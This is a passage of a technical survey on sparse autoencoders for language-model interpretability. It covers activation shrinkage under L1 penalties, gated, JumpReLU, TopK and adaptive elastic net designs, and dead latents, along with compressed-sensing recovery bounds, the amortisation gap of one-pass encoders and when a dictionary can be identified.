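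γ describes whole reconstructions, so it can be close to 1 even when some activations are too high and others too low. It can also reflect failed training. One L1 SAE on Gemma 7B had a γ of 2.18, and only 9% of its latents were alive. The formula above also holds for a trained SAE if no rescaling of a latent's encoder output would lower the loss, so a γ above 1 suggests that this SAE had not converged.

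### Why rescaling repairs only part of the bias

One repair is to scale the activations back up. Wright and Sharkey froze a trained SAE, removed the penalty and learned one scaling factor per latent. This reduced the squared error by 6%. Replacing a layer's activations with SAE reconstructions makes the language model worse at predicting text, and the scaling factors undid 16% of that damage. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. Retraining the encoder without the penalty made the codes much less sparse.

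The corrections partly matched the theory. Weakly active latents needed larger scaling factors, and the amount added to each activation had almost no relation to its strength, as expected if every activation shrinks by the same amount. But latents that were active more often needed more correction, which the one-feature calculation does not predict.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a learned shift to the scaling factor and tested this correction on a one-layer language model. The correction brought γ close to 1 but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality between the L1 SAE and their own design.

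*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a much larger improvement from a test that Gao and colleagues designed. The test keeps the atoms selected for each input and refits their activations to minimise reconstruction error. Refitting closed 91% of the reconstruction gap for an L1 SAE and raised its activations by nearly a quarter on average, but it did not change the average activation of a TopK SAE.

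The experiments differ in several ways, but the lasso formula suggests one reason for the contrast. The shrinkage λG⁻¹1 depends on which atoms are active together, so a single factor and shift for each latent can be right only on average, whereas refitting corrects each input separately. None of these repairs restores features that the penalty has set to zero, and refitting doesn't change atoms that were learned under the penalty. A lower error after refitting doesn't mean that the activations are closer to the truth, because least squares reduces the error even when the support is wrong.

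### Designs that stop penalising magnitude

An ordinary ReLU encoder uses the same number to decide whether a latent is active and to estimate how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict between these two uses with a feature that is present half the time. When the feature is absent, interference from other features gives encoder outputs centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the outputs are centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

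With no bias, ReLU activates the latent on half of the inputs where the feature is absent. A bias of −1 cuts this to 16%, but it also shrinks outputs of 1.5 and 2.5 to 0.5 and 1.5. Doubling the shrunken outputs restores their average but gives 1 and 3, which doubles the original difference between them. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 also activates on 16% of the inputs where the feature is absent, but it leaves 1.5 and 2.5 unchanged.

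Their gated SAE uses one part of the encoder, the gate, to decide which latents are active and another part to estimate their activations. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Both parts use the same encoder directions, and a trained gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. On the Gemma 7B attention outputs, γ was between 0.99 and 1.04. Across the models tested, gated SAEs often needed only half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality.

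During training, the gate's outputs must also reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder, so that the penalised values can't influence the atoms. Unfreezing the copy made results worse, which suggests that the penalty can distort a dictionary as well as its activations. But the distortion may be modest, because the best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best L1 dictionary when a stronger search algorithm replaced the encoders.

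JumpReLU SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. If the atoms are perpendicular, the loss is lowest when every activation whose square exceeds λ stays at full strength and the rest are zero. The number of active latents has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient of the average loss from encoder outputs close to the threshold. Training settles where activations at the threshold reduce the error by just enough to offset the penalty. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty.

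These designs keep the penalty from directly shrinking activations, but they can still select the wrong atoms, such as the merged atom in the last section. TopK also forces every input to have the same number of active latents, however many features are present. On Gemma 2 9B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

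A latent is dead if ReLU or TopK sets it to zero on every input. It then receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so ordinary training can't revive it directly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the latents in their TopK SAEs died without countermeasures. They initialized each encoder direction parallel to its atom and added a loss, AuxK, that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million.

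### The adaptive lasso and the elastic net

One of statisticians' remedies for the lasso's biases is the adaptive lasso, which Hui Zou introduced in 2006. It solves the problem twice, and the second pass multiplies each atom's penalty by a weight w_i, such as 1 divided by the atom's activation in the first pass. These weights penalize small activations heavily and shrink large ones only slightly.

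For λ = 0.5 and perpendicular atoms, the feature at 10 comes out as 9.5 in the first pass, gets a weight of about 0.105 and ends at 9.95. The feature at 0.6 comes out as 0.1, gets a weight of 10 and ends at zero. The method therefore reduces shrinkage for strong features but increases it for weak ones.

The weights also relax irrepresentability. An inactive atom now stays off if

d_jᵀD_S G⁻¹w_S ≤ w_j

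In the three-atom example with c = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, the first pass gives (0.86, 0.86, 0.07), so the weights are about 1.17, 1.17 and 14. The left-hand side for the false atom is 1.4, far below its weight of 14, and the second pass returns (0.88, 0.88, 0). Reweighting works only if the first pass gives the true atoms substantial activations.

The elastic net, from Zou and Trevor Hastie in 2005, adds a squared penalty λ₂‖h‖² to the L1 penalty. With perpendicular atoms, the activation becomes (z − λ)/(1 + 2λ₂), so shrinkage gets worse, but the solution is more stable. If a dictionary contains two identical atoms, every way of dividing an activation between them has the same lasso loss, whereas the elastic net's loss is lowest when they share it equally. The drawback is that duplicate atoms tend to be active together.

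### Dead latents as a symptom of instability

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that dead latents and shrinkage share a geometric cause. When active atoms overlap heavily, a small change in x can produce a large change in the lasso code. For two active atoms with overlap r, the code can change by up to 1/√(1 − r) times as much as the input, or about 3 times at r = 0.9 and 10 times at r = 0.99. A one-pass encoder with moderate weights can't reproduce changes this steep. They say training then pushes the outputs of the affected latents below zero, where ReLU cuts off the gradient and the latents die.

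The lasso code varies continuously with x whenever it is unique, so their description of it as discontinuous is too strong. They also don't prove that training kills latents whose codes are hard to predict.

Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), combines the two older methods. It keeps a running average of each latent's activation, which avoids a second pass, and gives latents with low averages a heavier L1 penalty. It also adds a small squared penalty. They prove that with fixed weights, the ideal code changes by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the change in the input. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, λ₂ was 0.0001, so this bound is about 35. The bound rules out the worst instability but still allows changes as steep as those from two active atoms with an overlap of 0.999.

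Another theorem states that, in an idealised limit, the method finds the true support and eliminates shrinkage without requiring the irrepresentability condition. This support is "global", meaning it includes every feature active anywhere in the data, not just those active on a particular input. In the limit, the L1 penalty vanishes for all of these features, leaving only the squared penalty, which doesn't favour sparse codes. The theorem therefore does not establish that the right latents will be active on a given token.

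A single weight per latent also treats rare features as if they were weak. A feature with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 has an average activation of 0.001, while one with strength 1 on one token in ten averages 0.1. With the settings used for Llama, the rarer, stronger feature would get an L1 penalty up to ten times as heavy.

### What the tests found

The synthetic test used 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 features active on each input at strengths between 1 and 3. Each atom was a mix of its own random direction and one direction shared by all atoms, and the proportions of the mix set the average overlap ρ between atoms. At ρ = 0, all the designs worked reasonably well, and the AEN-SAE had no dead latents. The table gives the results at ρ = 0.9 and on the two language models.

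| Test | Active latents (approx.) | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ρ = 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic, ρ = 0.9 | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 54.7% | 66.5% |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
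| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

In the first row, the TopK SAE had only about 24 live latents, 16 of which were active on every input. The AEN-SAE had about 600. Chaudhry and colleagues knew the true atoms but did not report how well either SAE matched them, so it is unclear whether the extra live latents correspond to true features. The explained variance is weak evidence that they do, because the common direction alone accounts for about 41% of the variance in this setting.

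The paper attributes the failures at high overlap to a violation of irrepresentability. The condition does fail in this test, but because the overlaps are both very high and slightly uneven. As the last section showed, neither overcompleteness nor high overlap is enough to violate it. With 16 active features and an overlap of exactly 0.9 between every pair of atoms, the condition holds by a margin of about 0.007. But atoms with exactly equal positive overlaps are always linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. With 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, the overlaps must vary, and very small variations are enough to eliminate that margin. By a rough estimate for random atoms of this kind, about one inactive atom in ten would violate the condition on a typical input.

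The comparison with TopK can't confirm that instability of the L1 solution kills latents, because TopK has no L1 penalty. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) instead explain dead latents using the average activation vector μ. A latent's encoder output is the dot product of its encoder direction with μ, which is the same for every input, plus a term that varies with the input. If μ is large, latents pointing away from it are never active, and in a TopK SAE the few most closely aligned with it are selected for every input.

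They derived formulas for the share of latents that are dead before training begins, using only the ratio of μ's length to the spread of activations, the number of test inputs and, for TopK, the share of latents allowed to be active. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that were never in the top k. Subtracting μ from the inputs cut the initial death rate from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

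The hard synthetic test has this problem. All the atoms share a direction and all the activations are positive, so the inputs have a large mean, about nine times their spread. Chaudhry and colleagues describe no step that removes it. For a TopK SAE with 16 active latents, the formula of Simon and colleagues predicts that about 95% of latents will be dead at the start of training, close to the 97.7% found after training. So the large mean could account for most of the dead latents without any instability in the lasso.

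On the language models, the AEN-SAE had fewer dead latents in five of the six comparisons but explained less of the variance in all six. It also didn't eliminate shrinkage. On Pythia with about 128 active latents, the L1 norm of its reconstructions was 88% of the inputs', compared with 95% for TopK. The paper attributes the more even use of latents to stronger penalties on frequently active ones, but its formula gives those latents weaker penalties.

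The TopK SAEs in these comparisons also lacked AuxK, and their death rates on Llama resemble those Gao and colleagues saw without countermeasures. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. Training ordinary L1 SAEs on centred data and varying only the overlap between atoms would test the instability account more fairly.

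## What a one-pass encoder can recover

In the last two sections, we assumed that the lasso code is found exactly, which normally takes many steps for each input, but an SAE encoder takes only one. To judge how much this limits recovery, we first need to know how well any method could do, and compressed sensing gives the most complete answer.

### When only one sparse code fits

A dictionary D has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order s, with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if every code h with at most s nonzero entries satisfies

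(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

D changes the squared length of an s-sparse code by at most a fraction δ. For s = 2, the smallest possible δ is the coherence, and larger values of s extend the same condition to larger groups of atoms.

This property makes sparse codes unique. Suppose that two codes h and h′, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation vector, so Dh = Dh′. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. If D has the RIP of order 2k, the lower bound gives

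(1 − δ)‖h − h′‖² ≤ ‖D(h − h′)‖² = 0

and so h = h′.

The proof uses only the lower bound, and a weaker condition would be enough. Chou and colleagues show that k-sparse codes are unique exactly when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. This requires at least 2k dimensions, and 2k are enough for a suitable dictionary.

Non-negative codes can be unique under weaker conditions than codes that may have either sign. The first section's example has four atoms in three dimensions, so they can't all be independent. If codes may have either sign, the vector (2, 2, 0) is ambiguous, because it equals both twice the first atom plus twice the second and three times the fourth minus the third. If two different non-negative codes give the same vector, one of them must have at least three active atoms, so a vector has at most one non-negative code with two active atoms.

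Knowing that the sparsest code is unique doesn't help much in finding it, because the search is NP-hard in general and a little noise can change the answer drastically. L1 minimisation avoids both problems if the RIP constant of order 2k is below 1/√2 (about 0.71). It then recovers every k-sparse code exactly, and no weaker limit on the constant would guarantee this.

With noise, x = Dz + e, where the error e has length at most η. Among all codes that reconstruct x to within η, we take the one with the smallest L1 norm. Its distance from the true code satisfies

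‖h − z‖₁ ≤ C σ_k(z) + C′ √k η

where σ_k(z) is the sum of all but the k largest activations, and C and C′ depend only on δ. The error therefore grows in proportion to the noise, and a tail of weak extra features does limited damage. The lasso has a similar bound with its own residual in place of η, as long as that residual is at least as long as the noise. If the k active atoms are perpendicular and there is no noise, the residual has length λ√k. The bound is then a multiple of kλ, which is exactly the total shrinkage. None of these bounds rules out small false activations.

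### Random dictionaries and given ones

Random dictionaries help explain how a dictionary with far more atoms than dimensions can have this property. Suppose the entries of D are independent Gaussians, scaled so that atoms have length close to one. For a single fixed code h, the squared length of Dh is then a sum of d independent terms. The probability that it differs from its average by more than a fraction δ is at most 2exp(−cdδ²), for some constant c.

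A finite set of codes is enough to cover all sparse codes at once. There are at most (eM/k)^k ways to choose k atoms from M, and for each choice, a finite grid of codes can represent all the others. The size of the grid grows exponentially with k. The combined probability of failure is small once cdδ² exceeds the logarithm of the total number of grid codes. For a fixed δ, this means that d must exceed a constant times k ln(M/k). Chou and colleagues add that no dictionary, random or not, can give error bounds like the one above with fewer dimensions than some constant times k ln(M/k).

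The argument shows that most dictionaries have the property, but not whether a particular one does. A direct check would have to examine every group of 2k atoms. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, like the one Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Llama, and k = 32, there are about 10²³⁸ such groups. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, note that computing even the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms is usually intractable. Mathematicians also don't know a deterministic way to build dictionaries this efficient. The best known deterministic constructions need nearly k² dimensions.

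Showing that a dictionary fails is much easier, because one pair of atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.71 is enough. The TopK dictionaries in that Llama experiment contained nearly identical atoms, so the L1 guarantee doesn't apply to them for any k. It might still apply to most of their atoms after researchers remove the duplicates, and sampling groups of atoms would give a rough idea of whether it does.

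### Reading features out linearly

L1 minimisation is a nonlinear procedure, and an SAE encoder is close to a linear one. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often merge. Features are linearly represented if x = Az. They are linearly accessible if, in addition, a dot product with some fixed probe vector b_i approximately returns the strength of feature i. That dot product is

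b_iᵀx = z_i b_iᵀa_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j b_iᵀa_j

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference from other active features. If activations are at most 1 and each overlap b_iᵀa_j is below ε/k, interference stays below ε for every k-sparse code. Random atoms, used as their own probes, satisfy the overlap condition when d is around k² ln(M)/ε².

Garg and colleagues prove that any linear readout that works for all k-sparse codes needs at least a constant times (k²/ln k) ln(M/k) dimensions, which is nearly quadratic in k, even if the probes differ from the atoms. The table of overlaps b_iᵀa_j has M rows and M columns, but its rank is at most d. A low-rank table with values near 1 on its diagonal must have some large entries off the diagonal, and the same is true of any large enough subset of the features. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that some probe has at least 2k overlaps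 larger than ε/k in magnitude. At least k of these have the same sign, so when those k features are active together, the interference exceeds ε.

The same bound applies to encoders of the form ReLU(Wx + b) if features are either on or off and each latent must be positive exactly when its feature is present. A latent is positive when a dot product exceeds a fixed cut-off, which is still a linear readout. JumpReLU also has a fixed cut-off, but a TopK encoder's cut-off changes from input to input, so the theorem doesn't directly cover TopK.

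Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a million features, 100 of them active. With all constants set to 1, the formula for nonlinear recovery gives about 920 dimensions and the formula for linear readout gives 20,000. A model with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two.

These figures show how the costs scale, and I would not use either as a threshold.

Wainwright's result for the lasso specifies its constants and gives about 2,900 dimensions for a random dictionary of this size. On the linear side, the constant in the lower bound is unknown. The version for continuous activations covers this example only for errors above 2.2, which makes it uninformative because activations are at most 1. The on-or-off version nominally covers the example, but its proof relies on a rank bound that holds only up to about k = 60 for a million features. As an upper bound, the random construction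 with its own constants would need about 2.2 million dimensions to keep errors below 0.5, more than one per feature.

### Typical inputs

The quadratic cost comes from the worst possible combination of features, where every overlap with one probe pushes the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, relaxes this. The active features form one fixed set, the atoms point in random directions, and the readout may fail with a small probability p. Without noise, all M readouts are then within ε of the truth if

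d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/p)

The required number of dimensions is now proportional to k because random overlaps partly cancel, as they did for irrepresentability. For the million-feature example, with ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. The improvement is smaller than the change from k² to k suggests because the constants are larger.

| Method | What it must get right | Dimensions for M = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
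|---|---|---|
| L1 minimisation | Exact code, every input | 920 (constant set to 1) |
| Lasso | Support, typical inputs | 2,900 |
| Linear readout | All errors below 0.5, typical inputs | 15,300 (sufficient) |
| Linear readout with a cut-off | Support, every input | 20,000 (constant set to 1) |

A few mistakes among the million readouts may be tolerable. Vompa also approximates the interference as Gaussian, which lets us estimate how many mistakes to expect. In 4,096 dimensions, with every active feature at strength 1, the interference on each latent has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A cut-off of 0.7 would miss about 3 of the 100 active features and wrongly activate about 4 others.

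That good result depends on the features having equal strengths. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the interference falls to 0.09. A cut-off of 0.4 again lets in about 4 false features, but misses about 40 of the 100 true ones. With little noise, the lasso could still find most of the missed features. On typical inputs, then, a one-pass readout mainly fails by missing weak features.

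Vompa acknowledges that the connection to language models is speculative. The guarantee also assumes that feature directions are random, so related features that occur together and point in similar directions would weaken it, as they would for the lasso.

### Why one pass cannot be exact

O'Neill and colleagues proved that no one-pass encoder recovers every sparse code, as described in the first section. Recovery here means getting the exact activations, not just identifying which features are active. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap because the encoder spreads the computation of inference over all inputs by learning one fixed rule.

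The proof needs only inputs with one or two active features. Let P = WA. Then P_ij is the value latent i receives when only feature j is active, at strength 1. We leave out the bias for now.

- **One feature active.** Latent i must return 1 for its own feature, so P_ii = 1. It must stay off for any other feature, so P_ij ≤ 0.
- **Two features active.** When features i and j are both on, latent i receives 1 + P_ij and must still return 1, so P_ij = 0.

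Repeating this for every pair makes P the identity matrix, which has rank M. But P passes through only d dimensions, so its rank is at most d, which is less than M. Adding a bias doesn't remove the contradiction. Comparing latent i's output with and without feature j still shows that P_ij must be zero. The bias can't be positive, or the latent would turn on for other features, so the diagonal entries are at least 1 and P still has rank M.

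The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, but we can estimate it from the same limit on rank. If every diagonal entry of P is 1, its squared entries sum to at least M²/d. The off-diagonal entries therefore have a root mean square of at least about √(1/d − 1/M), or 0.015 for an SAE the size of the Llama one. With 64 active features and interference of random sign, the error on each latent is about 0.12. ReLU zeroes out negative interference on inactive latents, but interference of either sign changes the values of active ones.

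In their main experiments, O'Neill and colleagues used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They compared the SAE encoder with encoders that have a hidden layer and with methods that solve for each code separately.

When trained directly on the true codes, the encoder with 1,024 hidden units reached a code MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE's. When the methods had the true dictionary, encoders with a hidden layer did nearly 10% better than the SAE, and optimising each code individually did best. When the methods had neither the true codes nor the true dictionary, sparse coding beat every other method on codes by more than 10%. Sparse coding and the hidden-layer encoders also learned dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's. The SAE's disadvantage was slightly greater in a larger test that again used the true codes for training, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and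 20 active.

The true activations in these experiments came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. A ReLU encoder can't output negative numbers, so some of its disadvantage against sparse coding may come from this mismatch. Comparing the two kinds of encoder is cleaner if both end in a ReLU.

On GPT-2, the latents from the encoder with a hidden layer were also easier to explain, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that their sparse coding was poorly optimised. Interpretability scores are also weak evidence of recovery, as the first section showed.

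Vompa tried a different remedy, an SAE that repeatedly corrects its TopK code using the part of the input it has not yet explained. On CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, 16 rounds of correction raised explained variance from 70% to 76%. On Qwen3-4B, a language model, they left explained variance unchanged, and the reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more. A matching pursuit SAE with the same computing budget reduced that damage by more than half. But in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, matching pursuit reconstructed inputs better without recovering the true features better.

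### Encoders that start near the truth

Earlier work proved that a single ReLU layer can recover sparse codes, which seems to contradict the theorem. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) considers an encoder whose directions are already within a small distance δ of the true atoms. The interference on any latent is then at most (μ + δ) times the total activation, where μ is the coherence. The paper sets the ReLU's cut-off at twice the average of this bound.

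An inactive latent can turn on only if the total activation is more than twice its average. If strengths are independent, lie between a and b and have mean m, the probability of this is at most exp(−2km²/(b − a)²). Active latents stay on if the weakest possible feature is strong enough, which roughly requires

k(μ + δ) ≤ a/(b + 2m)

This condition is demanding. For strengths spread evenly between 1 and 10, as in the paper's simulations, the right-hand side is about 0.05. A random dictionary the size of the Llama SAE has a coherence of about 0.10, so it fails the condition even with one active feature. The simulations used up to 4,096 atoms in 100 dimensions, with at most about two features active.

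*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2018) shows that gradient descent started near the true dictionary converges to a small neighbourhood of it. The paper also finds that ReLU encoders need some bias to produce consistent codes, but that too much bias interferes with the descent.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that these guarantees are local and probabilistic. They assume an encoder that starts close to the truth, and they hold for most inputs from a particular distribution. The amortisation theorem concerns exact recovery on all sparse inputs, so both results can hold. Their criteria for success also differ. An encoder that finds the right support on nearly every input but gets every activation slightly wrong could satisfy Rangamani and colleagues' theorem and still have an amortisation gap.

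### Encoder or dictionary

If the encoder were the main problem, researchers could fix it by keeping an SAE's dictionary and solving for each code instead of using the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at strengths between 0 and 1. They used just enough dimensions for compressed sensing to work, such as 47 for 100 features.

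Another experiment tested new combinations of familiar features. During training, one chosen feature appeared only alongside features from one half of the feature list, and at test time only alongside features from the other half. An encoder that had learned which features usually occur together would fail here, whereas a method that solves each input from scratch doesn't rely on those learned patterns.

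They solved for codes with FISTA, a fast iterative algorithm for the lasso. With the true dictionary, FISTA reached a code MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones at every size, so the problem was solvable throughout. The SAEs' own codes mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.4, and FISTA scored about the same when it used the SAEs' dictionaries. A classical method that alternates between solving for codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary scored 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes.

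Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the dictionary. The learned atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, and no choice of λ made up for that. At 5,000 features, tuning λ raised the score for some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the score with the true dictionary.

The TopK SAE was an exception, because its encoder seems to account for most of the loss. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. In a separate test at the same size, its own encoder levelled off at an MCC of roughly 0.35 to 0.45. This fits the theory. With 10 active features in 47 dimensions, interference on a one-pass readout would typically be about 0.27, compared with an average strength of 0.5 for the active features. Swapping encoders can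 reveal this loss only when the dictionary is good, since no method can find correct codes with the wrong atoms.

A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily help with combinations of features missing from the training data. In a small example with three features in two dimensions, adding a hidden layer of 256 units made recovery nearly perfect on the pairs seen in training. But the encoder assigned every input with the remaining pair to one of the training pairs.

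With 5,000 or more features, the alternating method failed too. Its atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, and its code MCC fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take this as evidence that learning the dictionary is the central unsolved problem at scale. But they trained on 5,000 inputs at every size, so with 5,000 features, each appeared only about 10 times. When they varied the amount of data with 100 features, the alternating method scored about 0.5 when each feature appeared 10 times and 0.98 when each appeared 100 times. A shortage of data could therefore explain most of the failure. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE learned nearly all of 3,200 equally common features, so having many features doesn't by itself prevent recovery.

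In the 100-feature test, however, increasing the data to as many as 100,000 inputs barely improved the ReLU and TopK SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAE's score fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

### Probing language models

On real activations there is no true dictionary to swap in, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes to perform eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying a profession from a biography or the language of a passage. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

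| Input to the classifier | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Codes from the alternating method | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Pythia, the differences are within measurement uncertainty, and the dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens. On Gemma, the alternating method beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat raw activations on six. This shows that solving for each code is practical with 16,384 atoms and preserves slightly more useful information than the SAE.

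It doesn't show which part of the SAE was at fault, because the alternating method changes both the dictionary and the way of finding codes. Accurate classification also doesn't require true features, since raw activations did almost as well as the best codes without separating any features. The tests used familiar kinds of text, and no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts, so the failure on new combinations has appeared only in synthetic data so far.

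## When the dictionary itself can be learned from data

The SAEs in the last section had to learn their dictionaries from data, and most did so badly. Poor training may explain much of this, but some data do not determine a dictionary, whatever the method. An example with two features shows why.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose feature 1 lies along the first axis and feature 2 along the second, and feature 2 is always active at half the strength of feature 1. Every input is then a multiple of (1, 0.5), so a single atom in that direction reproduces every input with one active latent instead of two. When feature 1 has strength 1, the L1 norm also falls, from 1.5 to 1.12. The two axes cannot be recovered from these data, and a sparsity penalty favours the merged atom.

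Varying the ratio of the two features' strengths is not always enough to recover them. If feature 2 is anywhere from a quarter to four times as strong as feature 1, the inputs fill a wedge between the directions (4, 1) and (1, 4). With codes of either sign, any two non-parallel atoms in the plane can reproduce every input. With non-negative codes, the two atoms must enclose the wedge, and the pair that gives the codes the smallest L1 norm lies exactly along its edges, each 14 degrees from a true feature. The edges would match the true features only if each feature sometimes appeared almost alone.

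The direction of feature 1 can be identified if feature 1 occurs with different features on different inputs. If it sometimes occurs with feature 3 instead of feature 2, the inputs with features 1 and 3 fill a second plane, which meets the first only along the direction of feature 1.

### When only one dictionary fits

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) turned this idea into a general theorem. The theorem assumes that x = Az holds exactly, with at most k active features per input. Every 2k atoms must be linearly independent, so that sparse codes are unique. Every possible set of k features must also occur on several inputs, with different mixtures of strengths. Any dictionary with M atoms that reproduces the data exactly, using at most k atoms per input, is then the same as the true one apart from the order, sign and scale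 of its atoms.

Let T be the number of ways to choose k features from M. The proof compares the true dictionary with another dictionary that also fits the data.

1. Take kT inputs with the same true support S. Each has one of T possible supports in the rival dictionary, so at least k of them share a rival support S′.
2. These k inputs span the k-dimensional space of the true atoms in S. They also lie in the space of the rival atoms in S′, which has at most k dimensions, so the two spaces are identical.
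3. Two true supports that differ in one feature give spaces that intersect in k − 1 dimensions, spanned by the atoms they share. Matching these intersections with those of the rival, and repeating the step, reduces the spaces to single lines. Each true atom then lies on the same line as one rival atom.

This takes kT inputs for each of T supports, or kT² in total. If the strengths are random, k + 1 inputs per support are enough, because k + 1 random inputs almost never lie in a k-dimensional subspace unless they share a support. Hillar and Sommer draw these strengths between 0 and 1, so the theorem covers non-negative activations like those of an SAE.

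For 16 features with 3 active, as in the small test by O'Neill and colleagues, T is 560 and 2,240 inputs are enough. For an SAE with 131,072 latents and 32 active, the same formula gives about 10¹³⁰ inputs. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeds in experiments with less data than their bounds require, at least when the compression is moderate.

They also describe an example with real data. Sparse coding of small patches of photographs normally produces atoms that look like short edges. If a random projection first halves the number of dimensions, the learned atoms look like noise. Yet the codes stay essentially the same, and correlating them with the original patches recovers the edges. So a dictionary can be right even if its atoms look meaningless, as an SAE's atoms do when viewed as lists of numbers.

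The theorem has two limits that matter more for SAEs than the sample size. It applies only to exact reconstruction, so it does not rule out a wrong dictionary that explains 90% of the variance. It also assumes a fixed number of atoms, although Peng and colleagues prove a version in which that number may vary.

### Why the true dictionary can be a local minimum

The sparsest factorisation can be hard to find even when it is unique. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) studied the L1 alternative, which looks for unit-length atoms and codes that reproduce the inputs exactly while minimising the total L1 norm of the codes. This problem is convex when the dictionary is fixed, but not when it is learned, because reordering the atoms or flipping their signs always gives another equally good solution. They therefore asked only whether the true dictionary is a local minimum,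 meaning that no small change to it lowers the total.

Suppose two atoms are perpendicular. If atom 1 tilts by a small angle ε towards atom 2, using atom 1 also adds a little of atom 2's direction, so the coefficient of atom 2 must change to compensate.

- **Feature 1 active alone, with strength z₁.** The code needs a coefficient of −εz₁ on atom 2, which adds ε|z₁| to the L1 norm.
- **Both features active.** The coefficient of atom 2 changes from z₂ to z₂ − εz₁. The L1 norm falls if z₁ and z₂ have the same sign and rises if they have opposite signs.

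The true dictionary is a local minimum if every combination of small tilts to its atoms raises the loss on some inputs by more than it lowers it on others. Inputs that contain one feature without the other keep the atoms in place.

Gribonval and Schnass worked out when a square dictionary, one with as many atoms as dimensions, can be learned from data. In their model, each feature is active independently with probability p, and its strength follows a normal distribution. With enough data, the true dictionary is a local minimum if, for every atom, the square root of the sum of its squared overlaps with the other atoms is below 1 − p. The number of inputs needed grows only as M ln M, times a constant that is larger for rare features. The model allows some inputs to have many active features.

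The overlap condition is strict. In a random square dictionary, the root of the summed squares is already about 1, so the condition fails however sparse the features are. A square dictionary also has no superposition. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (Geng, Wang and Wright, 2011) extends the analysis to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. The result allows roughly 1/μ active features, where μ is the coherence, and needs on the order of kM³ inputs.

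### How far the penalty moves the minimum

SAE training does not require exact reconstruction. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, analysed the average of ½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which is the SAE loss without the encoder. They assumed the following.

- **Supports.** Every set of k features is equally likely.
- **Activations.** Active features have uncorrelated strengths and uncorrelated signs, and none is weaker than some minimum strength.
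- **Atoms.** The absolute overlaps of an atom with any k others add up to at most 1/4.
- **Penalty and noise.** λ is at most a quarter of the minimum strength, and the noise vector is always shorter than λ.

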